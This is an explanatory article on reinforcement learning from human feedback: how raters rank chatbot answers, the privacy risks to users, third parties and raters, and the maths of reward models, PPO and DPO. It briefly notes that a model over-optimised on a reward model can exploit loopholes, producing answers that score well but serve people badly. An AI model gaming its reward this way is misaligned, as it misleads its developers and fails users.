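# Human Preference Ratings in AI Training and the Personal Data They Expose

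## How chatbots are trained on human judgements, and whose data is involved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Chatbot developers use it to turn a program that only continues text into one that gives answers people find useful. They pay people to write sample answers and to rank the chatbot's answers from best to worst. The industry calls these workers labelers, annotators or trainers, among other names; "rater" covers them all.

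Raters need questions and answers to judge, and many of the questions come from real conversations. Users may write to a chatbot about an illness, a marriage or a dispute at work, and a stranger may read what they wrote to grade the reply. Raters disclose personal information too, since their employers hold their contact details and their ratings record their opinions.

### Models, weights and pretraining

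A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. To write a whole answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion of them. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time over an enormous number of examples, and anything the model retains from its training text is stored in them.

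Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts its weights to make each actual next token more probable. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text from all stages of that model's training at more than 10 trillion tokens, some of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

A pretrained model has learned much about grammar, facts and style, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then calendar facts and other stray text typical of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which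 had also gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the goal of pretraining, predicting the next token on a web page, is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On the web, the text after a question may be another question, a joke or a wrong answer, and nothing marks the continuation that the person asking would have wanted.

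A programmer can easily write a formula that scores answers to a sum, and train a model to score well on it, but it is hard to write one for tact or clarity. People can often recognise a good answer even when they can't write down what makes it good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the difficulty of defining and measuring success in many applications as a main reason for using human judgements, since a system trained on a poor formula tends to exploit its loopholes.

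### The three steps of RLHF

Suppose a nurse in a small town asks a chatbot how to tell her manager about her epilepsy. The model gives four answers, A to D. A rater reads the question and ranks the answers B, D, A, C, from best to worst. Perhaps B suggests wording for the conversation, while C only tells her to consult a lawyer. Such a question has no answer key, and a second rater might well have ranked D first.

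In the first step, raters write exemplar answers for the model to imitate. For the nurse's question, a rater might write a short reply about when to raise the subject and how much medical detail to give. The developer then trains the pretrained model on many prompts paired with exemplar answers. A prompt is whatever a user, or a rater playing a user, types to the model, including the earlier turns of the conversation. The training technique is still next-token prediction, but after enough of this new material the model responds to a question with an answer. An exemplar answer shows the model one good response but not what makes other responses worse.

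Rankings supply that information in the second step. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, and a rater orders them from best to worst. The developer uses many of these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The reward model learns to match the raters' rankings, so in the nurse's case B should score higher than D, and C should score lowest. It can then score responses that no rater has seen. RLHF depends on this because the next step produces far more text than people could grade.

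The third step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The developer usually adds a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first step. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, so a chatbot trained too heavily to maximise its scores can end up with responses that score well but serve people badly. Developers can then collect fresh rankings of the improved model's responses and repeat the process.

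A user's prompt can enter at any of these steps, but raters work directly only on the first two. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, the prompts for the third step came entirely from customers and had no human labels. A conversation can therefore help shape a model without any rater having opened it. Whether someone reads a conversation and whether it is used for training are overlapping but separate privacy questions.

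### From video clips to private requests

Learning from human preferences is older than chatbots. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Accounts of RLHF usually start with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which did not involve language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. The clips lasted one or two seconds and contained no personal information, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. A reward model fitted to their choices then guided the training, and about an hour of human feedback was enough to produce novel behaviours such as a backflip.

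That changed when the method moved to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of their smaller model trained with human feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Longer summaries accounted for part of the gain from human feedback. One post printed in the paper is by a 20-year-old man who wants advice about a date with someone he met at a festival a few days before. He chose to write about it in public, but the dataset also includes her part in the story, although she wrote nothing herself. Stiennon and colleagues also released more than 64,000 of the raters' comparisons for other researchers to use.

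In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions with their InstructGPT models, taking most of the prompts from customers of OpenAI's service. ChatGPT followed later that year, trained in much the same way. By then the raw material had changed from public posts to requests that people had typed to a machine, often without thinking that a person might read them.

### Human rankings in current training

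RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that follows pretraining. Developers also use other sources of reward. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have an AI judge assess a response against each criterion, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. An AI judge can also replace the human rater and compare whole responses. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes this substitution to the difficulty of scaling up human annotation.

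Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent, yet finds that AI feedback has not replaced human data, which companies still regard as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 likewise lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to outside workers. Some evidence also suggests that comparisons capture things a rubric misses. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work at three levels of quality. Direct comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did, in less than half the time. The test covered 30 tasks in one profession and measured evaluation rather than training. Still, the nurse's question is closer to legal drafting than to arithmetic, and human rankings remain hardest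 to replace for questions of this kind.

It is hard to establish how much of a leading model's training relies on human rankings. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents confirm that people contribute but don't give the number of rankings.

### The people and the organisations

The nurse is the user, the person who types the prompt. Users have at least some relationship with the company that runs the chatbot, perhaps through an account and a privacy setting. According to OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, the company may train on interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' settings and opt-outs.

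Her manager is in a weaker position because he is a third person, someone a user writes about, and may never have used a chatbot. If the nurse writes that he was unkind to a colleague who had a seizure on the ward, her prompt contains an accusation against him and a medical fact about the colleague. Neither has a setting to switch off, and they are unlikely to find out that the conversation exists.

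The rater is the third kind of person whose data is at stake. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton in England, who was about to begin a doctorate in literature when he answered an online advertisement in December 2024. His job was to put questions to AI systems and evaluate the responses for correctness, conciseness and suitability. A rater who makes up the questions, as John did, exposes no user, but may reveal personal details by drawing on his or her own life for material. Even a ranking such as B, D, A, C, which contains nothing about the nurse, records one rater's judgement on how to talk about illness at work.

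The developer trains the model and usually runs the chatbot as well. The vendor recruits the raters and supplies their labour to the developer. John's advertisement came from Outlier, whose parent company, Scale AI, was one of the suppliers of raters for the Reddit summaries in 2020. Some developers use several vendors or hire contractors through general freelancing sites. This arrangement matters for privacy because it can spread the data across several parties. The developer may hold the nurse's conversation while a vendor holds the rater's name and payment details, and a rater employed by neither company may see a copy of the conversation.

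### Three routes of exposure

Personal information can escape from this process in three ways.

**A person reads the conversation.** Personal data can be exposed without an accident or attack, because raters read conversations as part of their job. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Meta also uses contractors for this work. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits what contractors see, but that those on projects to personalise its AI may access certain personal information. How much this exposes the nurse depends on who reads her conversation and what personal details remain in it.

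Prompts, rankings and staff records are stored in files, which are sometimes shared too widely or stolen. Business Insider (2026) obtained a spreadsheet of occupations from the vendor Handshake's work for OpenAI. Anyone with the link could open it, and it contained the personal email addresses of hundreds of contractors who worked as raters. The cause was a document-sharing mistake that could have happened in any business.

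Training on a text changes a model's weights, so the model may later reproduce part of that text or behave in a way that lets an outsider work out that the text was in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues filtered personally identifiable information out of their training prompts so that their models would not learn sensitive details about customers. This precaution does not show how often such leaks happen.

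A safeguard against one route of exposure may do nothing about another. A confidentiality agreement binds the rater who reads the nurse's message, but it doesn't secure a badly protected server. Deleting her conversation from the server protects it from later theft, but doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. Barring all human readers would keep strangers from seeing her words, but an AI judge could still turn them into training data.

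## What raters do: writing exemplar answers and ranking responses

Raters produce four kinds of output: exemplar answers, rankings, absolute scores, and written critiques or edits. A single task may include several of these. Raters have to read the prompt to produce any of them, so the choice of output does little to protect the user's privacy. The four kinds differ in what a developer can learn from them and in how much of the rater's own writing is stored.

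### Four kinds of output

A rater writing an exemplar answer to the nurse's question starts with only her prompt and an empty text box. The developer stores the prompt and the answer as a pair.

Raters rank two or more responses from the model, and ranking only two is a pairwise choice. The data file records the order but not the rater's reasons. From the order B, D, A, C, a developer can extract six preference pairs, since each answer ranks above every answer after it. In general, K responses give K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The order is only relative, so B may be the best of four bad answers.

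An absolute score would show that. The rater judges one response at a time on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, and often also answers yes-or-no questions about particular faults. But raters use scales differently. A strict rater's 4 may be a generous rater's 6, even when both would rank the same answer first.

Raters can critique a response by explaining what is wrong with it, or edit it by rewriting only the parts that need to change. Critiques and edits are the most detailed outputs raters produce, but they can also repeat private details from the prompt. If a rater writes that a response ignores a colleague's seizure mentioned in the prompt, the critique now contains the colleague's medical history too, and a filter that cleans only prompts will miss it.

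Scale AI's *RLHF*, a page of the vendor's technical documentation, includes a sample record that combines several kinds of rater feedback. The record contains one prompt and two model responses, each with separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness and tone. It also includes the rater's chosen response, a rating on a numerical scale, a written justification and a rewritten version of one of the responses.

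### InstructGPT in 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is the best documented case, although it is now history. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site. They selected them with a screening process that had four criteria:

- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and the researchers checked the marks against their own.
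- **Ranking responses.** The researchers again measured agreement with their own judgements.
- **Writing answers to delicate prompts.** The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
- **Self-assessment.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average grade of 6 for the writing, though the final selection was subjective.

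Raters wrote exemplar answers for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked responses to about 33,000. Another 31,000 prompts were used for reinforcement learning. Of the prompts for exemplar answers, raters had written 11,295 themselves and only 1,430 came from customers. Of the prompts for ranking, 6,623 came from raters and 26,584 from customers. Raters therefore saw customers' prompts mostly while ranking responses.

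For each of these prompts, a rater saw between four and nine responses. The rater gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked the whole set and could tie responses of similar quality. Because the reward model is trained on pairs of responses, nine responses could supply up to 36 comparisons, all attached to one customer's prompt.

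Training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, hired without the screening, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to explain their agreement.

Ouyang and colleagues took customers' prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where informed consent was easier to get than in customers' finished products. Whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model, an alert announced that prompts could help train future versions. The researchers also capped each customer's contribution, at 200 prompts per user ID according to the main text and about 200 per organisation according to an appendix. A large firm with many user IDs could contribute far more under the first limit than under the second. The cap's stated purpose was variety, but it also limited how much of one customer's material could enter the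 data.

The researchers filtered personally identifiable information only from the training set, but raters also ranked responses to 14,399 customer prompts that the researchers held back to check the reward model. As the researchers describe it, the alert was about training models, so a customer could easily have read it without realising that a contractor might see the prompt.

One smaller precaution limited what raters saw. The project began before suitable customer prompts existed, so raters invented some, partly from the uses people described when applying to OpenAI's waiting list. One rater read a list of these applications and reduced them to vague tasks, removing anything specific to an applicant, and the other raters worked from those tasks.

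### Anthropic's interface in 2022

Anthropic avoided the problem of using customers' prompts by having raters hold the conversations themselves. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a rater typed a request, saw two responses, picked one and continued the conversation from there, making about four choices in a typical conversation. On the helpfulness task, raters picked the more helpful and honest response. On the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

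Raters who ask the questions themselves know what they meant, so they don't have to guess what another user wanted. The drawback is that the data comes from a narrow range of people. At an early stage, roughly 20 workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had produced about 80% of it.

Bai and colleagues chose their regular raters for the quality and variety of their conversations, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. Raters also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the raters', they matched about 63% of the time. This can't be compared with InstructGPT's 72.6%, which measures agreement among raters.

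### Rating in 2025 and 2026

Recent datasets make more use of how strongly raters prefer one response to another. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more than 6,400 raters judge about 40,000 pairs of responses. The prompts came from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They also justified their choice in 10 to 50 words, and could reject both responses if both were hopeless.

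Under the guidelines, raters are supposed to skip some tasks, including those that contain requests for medical, legal or financial advice, or real people's addresses or phone numbers. A strict rater might skip the nurse's question. Automated and manual filters removed some of this material before rating began, but raters still saw whatever the filters missed, because they had to read an address before they could flag it.

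Expertise matters more than it did in 2022. Wang and colleagues required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for programming. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, despite having the strongest models. MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), contains four judgements on each pair of responses, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Each rater judges helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and says how strong their preference is.

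Edited responses also serve as training data. In *HelpSteer3*, a companion project, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) divided the work between two groups of raters. One group wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each response, and the other revised the response to follow that feedback and summarised the changes. The researchers did not send a response for editing if most raters had found it perfect or useless, because it would need either no changes or a full replacement.

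The rubrics that AI judges apply may come from human choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 16 raters who compared long research reports in pairs, usually for 10 to 15 minutes each. Before starting, they had to match at least 80% of a set of reference judgements. Their choices supplied the data for learning the rubrics, which they did not write themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an AI model proposed criteria that might explain people's choices, and a statistical fit then gave each criterion a weight. Older formats remain in use, as in OpenAI's Project Lily, where raters judge four responses at a time.

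### Whose preference a ranking records

The user who wrote the prompt, the rater, and the developer whose guidelines the rater follows all influence a ranking, so it doesn't express only the rater's own preference, as the word "preference" would ordinarily suggest.

Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the user intended and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but acknowledged that raters could guess wrong. They also wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Yet for borderline cases in the final evaluations, they told raters to consider which response they would rather receive themselves. The resulting rankings combine the user's wishes, the company's rules and the rater's taste without distinguishing among them.

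Suppose a rater once told an employer about an illness and regretted it. Of the answers to the nurse, B suggests wording for the conversation with her manager, while D advises her to say nothing yet. The rater thinks D is wiser, but the guidelines put following the user's request first, and the nurse asked how to tell her manager. A conscientious rater therefore ranks B above D, and the preference pair records the developer's rule, not the rater's opinion. A rater who ranks D first does record a personal opinion, but quality control may well treat it as an error.

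Published guidelines leave limited room for personal opinion. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told raters to prefer the shorter of two responses they considered tied, and to keep first-person statements out of their justifications. In the editing project, Wang and colleagues classed an edit as bad if it followed the editor's own view of what was needed instead of the feedback. Such edits were common early on, and they were used to train a model to recognise unsatisfactory edits. Anthropic's red-teaming raters departed furthest from the everyday meaning of "preference", since they deliberately picked the response they judged worse. Tight guidelines help protect raters' privacy, because a choice that the rules dictate reveals little about the person who made it.

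A rule given to raters may not reflect the developer's settled preference. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the priority for the final evaluations, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

Disagreement between two careful raters is harder to resolve. One ranks B first because it does what the nurse asked. The other ranks D first because the guidelines also require harmless advice, and telling the manager now might cost her the job. Neither has misread anything. What the developer should do next depends on what raters are for, as Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Coyne distinguishes three roles:

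- **Extension.** Raters apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for. One of the two has guessed wrong, and the developer may overrule either.
- **Evidence.** Raters help the developer find something out. If the question is one of fact, more raters should help to settle it. If the question is what the public thinks, the split is itself the finding.
- **Authority.** Raters decide on the public's behalf, like a small legislature. A vote can settle the matter without proving the losing side mistaken, but only if the group is representative and the developer has agreed to be bound.

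Coyne classes InstructGPT as "extension", where raters apply the developer's judgment, and Anthropic's 2022 work as "evidence", where raters provide independent information. The InstructGPT classification is convincing, since OpenAI's researchers chose raters partly for agreeing with them. But Coyne points out that an instruction to check that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves raters unsure whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. Neither project recruited a representative sample, so neither could claim that its raters decided on the public's behalf.

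To resolve disagreement between raters in HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores closest to one another and rounded the result. They dropped the pair of answers if those three scores were more than two points apart. If five raters compared answers B and D, and three chose −2 while two chose +2, the procedure would keep the three matching scores and discard the other two. The final data would then show the same score as if all five raters had agreed.

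### Rankings as measurements

Developers usually treat a ranking as a measurement, with some error, of how good the responses are. Reasonable evidence supports this view. Raters agree far more often than they would by guessing. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data, the agreement rate was almost 80% on 300 samples. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the raters, although shared guidelines could produce the same result.

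How strongly raters say they prefer a response is also informative. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test on NVIDIA's data that compared one rater's judgement with those of the others. When the others agreed on which response was better, the remaining rater was more likely to agree with them if their preferences were stronger. The test left out cases where the other raters were divided.

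The same agreement rate can result from raters' mistakes or from real differences of opinion. Ignoring ties, if every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently finds it 84% of the time, two raters will agree on about 73% of comparisons (0.84² + 0.16²), close to InstructGPT's figure. They will also agree about 73% of the time if everyone agrees on 46% of comparisons and opinion on the rest is evenly divided (0.46 + 0.54/2). Adding raters would average out mistakes but only confirm a division of opinion. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, so the data cannot show which explanation fits a particular ranking.

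Filtering can make agreement look better than it was. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They attribute it partly to removing outlying judgements and pairs with large disagreements.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not measure a preference. They cite decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, form opinions on the spot, and interpret the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. In one dataset, the same person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another, a rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 for harm and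 a reworded version 0.

Across the pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 71% of raters' scores differed by 15 points or less and 17% by more than 30. The less consistent raters were also more lenient, so their errors did not simply cancel out. Removing them changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

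These tests used absolute scores, which limits what they show about rankings. A rater may score the same answer differently from week to week and still rank the better answer first every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses probably reflect stable preferences.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested the consistency of pairwise choices directly, on a small scale. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The questions came from their own ChatGPT histories, so they did not have to guess what another user would prefer.

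A strong preference shared by several raters can reasonably count as a measurement of quality under a given set of guidelines. The nurse's case is different because answers B and D rest on different views of what would be good for her, so one rater's ranking of them is closer to a stranger's decision on her behalf.

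## How a ranking changes a model's weights

Training uses rankings such as B, D, A, C to adjust a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. It does this through a loss, a formula whose value is high when the model fits the training data badly and low when it fits well. For each weight, the training program calculates how much a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Together, these results make up the gradient. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

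The methods below use different losses, and the loss determines which words a model learns to produce. In the formulas, x is a prompt, y is a response, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to y given x, and ln is the natural logarithm.

### Imitating an exemplar answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. For an exemplar answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss adds up one term per token:

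loss = −ln π(y₁ | x) − ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) − ln π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Suppose a rater's answer to the nurse begins "Ask for a", and each word is one token. If the model gives these words probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, their product is 0.01 and the loss so far is 4.6. Training pushes all three probabilities up, and pushes hardest on "Ask", which had the lowest probability. Because the loss depends only on the probability of the rater's exact words, training moves the model towards them even if it would have written a good paraphrase, such as one beginning "Request a".

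This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers usually mask the prompt, as Lambert explains. The model still receives the nurse's question as input, but the question's tokens don't count towards the loss, so the model learns to answer her and not to write her message. But if the exemplar answer mentions her epilepsy or the colleague's seizure on the ward, the model learns those words like any others in the answer, so masking protects her only partly. In a conversation with several turns, some developers train only on the last reply. Others mask only the user's turns and train on every reply, including earlier ones that may repeat what the user said.

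Repetition strengthens the effect. Ouyang and colleagues trained their models on the same example answers 16 times, so a rater's sentences could shape the weights 16 times. The models were overfitting after the first pass, meaning they fit the training examples at the expense of predicting new ones. The researchers continued because further passes improved both the reward model's scores and the raters' opinions of the output.

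### From an order to a set of scores

A ranking contains no wording for a model to copy, so developers first use it to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a model already trained on example answers. They replaced its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and response y. Their reward models had 6 billion weights even when the chatbot had 175 billion, partly because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

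Since raters supply only an order, developers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden strength p and sets the probability that a rater prefers response i to response j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e to the power of a score r turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

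The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.4 gives the higher-scoring response about 60%, and a lead of 1.5 gives it 82%.

The Bradley-Terry model makes the convenient but strong assumption that all the answers to a prompt fit on a single scale, and it treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of raters prefer B to D, the best-fitting score lead for B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, whether the raters were unsure or firmly divided. Lambert considers the model a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, but it can produce good chatbots without its scores accurately recording what raters think.

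### The reward model's loss, worked through

Call the preferred response in a pair y⁺ and the other y⁻. The loss for the pair is −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which is small when the preferred response has a clear lead. Ouyang and colleagues took the average over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs in an order of K responses:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × the sum over all pairs of ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the reward model currently scores the nurse's four answers at 1.0 for B, 0.6 for D, 0.2 for A and −0.5 for C. The rater ranked them B, D, A, C, which gives six pairs.

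| Pair, preferred answer first | Score difference | Probability of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, D | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| B, A | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| B, C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| D, A | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| D, C | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| A, C | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The mean loss is about 0.38. A reward model that gave all four answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69, so this one has learned something. It already puts the answers in the right order, but its loss could still be lower.

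Each pair pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down by the same amount, which is 1 minus the probability in the table. The push is 0.40 for B and D, but only 0.18 for B and C, which the model already separates well. Averaged over the six pairs, the net push is 0.15 up for B, 0.04 up for D, 0.06 down for A and 0.13 down for C. D's score barely moves because the downward push from its pairing with B cancels the upward push from its pairing with A, leaving only the upward push from its pairing with C.

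The program then works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the four scores, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The scores depended on the nurse's question and the text of every answer, including C, so all of that text influences the adjustments, though the reward model does not learn to write any of it.

The four pushes add up to zero, because each pair pushes one answer's score up and the other's down by the same amount. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the differences, the loss and the gradient unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues set one afterwards by shifting the scores until the raters' example answers averaged 0. Both answers in a pair always respond to the same prompt, so the loss contains no direct comparison between an answer to the nurse and an answer to somebody else.

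For a pair that raters always judge the same way, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so training keeps pushing the scores apart however large the gap becomes. This is one reason to limit repetition, and most developers make only one pass through the rankings, according to Lambert. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in even one pass when they shuffled all the pairs together as if they were unrelated, because with nine responses to a prompt, each response appeared in eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all of a prompt's pairs as a single unit, which also saved computing, since nine responses then needed nine runs through the reward model instead of 36.

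Most reward models learn only which response raters preferred, even when the raters also recorded how strongly they preferred it. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception because its loss subtracted a margin from the score difference, so a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other by more. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

### Training the chatbot on the scores

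Once the reward model can score any response, the chatbot itself can be the thing that changes. Let π₀ be a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage. Reinforcement learning looks for the weights that give the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

over many prompts x and the responses y that the chatbot generates for them. The logarithm is positive when the chatbot has become more likely than the frozen copy to give that response. Its average, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the chatbot has drifted, and β sets the price of drifting. With β at 0.5, a response that scores 1.0 and has doubled in probability is worth 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.65.

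The penalty guards against the reward model's errors. It also stops the chatbot from giving the same few high-scoring answers to everything, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains.

The program can't simply follow the slope of this formula as it does with the other losses, because generating a response involves picking one token or another, with nothing in between. It needs a method that learns from samples. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. For a chatbot, one round goes roughly like this:

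1. The chatbot writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts the penalty for drift.
3. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how well the response was likely to turn out. The difference between the result and this estimate is the advantage.
4. The program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
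5. After a few such adjustments, the program discards the batch and the updated chatbot writes new responses.

PPO's distinctive feature is a limit on the fourth step. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the chatbot wrote it. With a 20% limit, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. Without a limit, a few lucky samples can ruin a model. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best run on each task scored 1. Training with a 20% limit averaged 0.82, while training with neither a limit nor a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random. The limit applies to a single batch, whereas the penalty in the formula restrains the chatbot's total movement away from π₀.

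PPO had made Ouyang and colleagues' models worse at some standard language tests, so they also mixed in ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. Raters preferred the resulting 175-billion-weight model to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of the smallest model, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3. Imitating exemplar answers had contributed to these gains, but the PPO models also beat those trained by imitation alone.

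### The ideal solution

PPO approaches its goal in small steps, but the goal itself has an exact formula. For a given reward model and β, the best possible chatbot gives each response the probability

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, take the old probability, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and divide by whatever total Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In a simplified case, the chatbot can give the nurse only answers A and B, which start out equally likely, and B's reward is higher by 0.8. With β at 0.5, B's odds against A rise by a factor of exp(0.8/0.5), or about 4.95, which brings B's probability to about 83% and A's to about 17%. With a heavier penalty, at a β of 2, B's probability would rise only to 60%. With β at 0.1, B's probability would rise above 99.9%.

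The factor of 4.95 doesn't depend on the answers' original probabilities. An answer that the old model gave once in a million times would gain the same factor relative to its rival and still be very rare, and an answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero. In theory, a modest reward therefore mainly changes how often the chatbot gives answers it could already give. Imitation, by contrast, can teach a chatbot a sentence it would almost never have written. Actual training only approximates the ideal solution, though, and many small changes can add up to a chatbot that behaves very differently.

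### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. If the ideal chatbot follows from the rewards, then the rewards can be read off from the ideal chatbot. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × ln[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β × ln Z(x)

The last term looks like a serious obstacle, since calculating Z(x) would mean adding up every response the chatbot could possibly give. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels. Putting what remains into the pairwise loss, with the chatbot in training in place of the ideal one, produces the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

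loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The nurse's two answers can be used to check this. B went from 50% to 83%, and A went from 50% to 17%. The natural logarithms of the new-to-old ratios are 0.51 for B and −1.09 for A. They differ by 1.6, and multiplying that by a β of 0.5 gives the original reward difference of 0.8.

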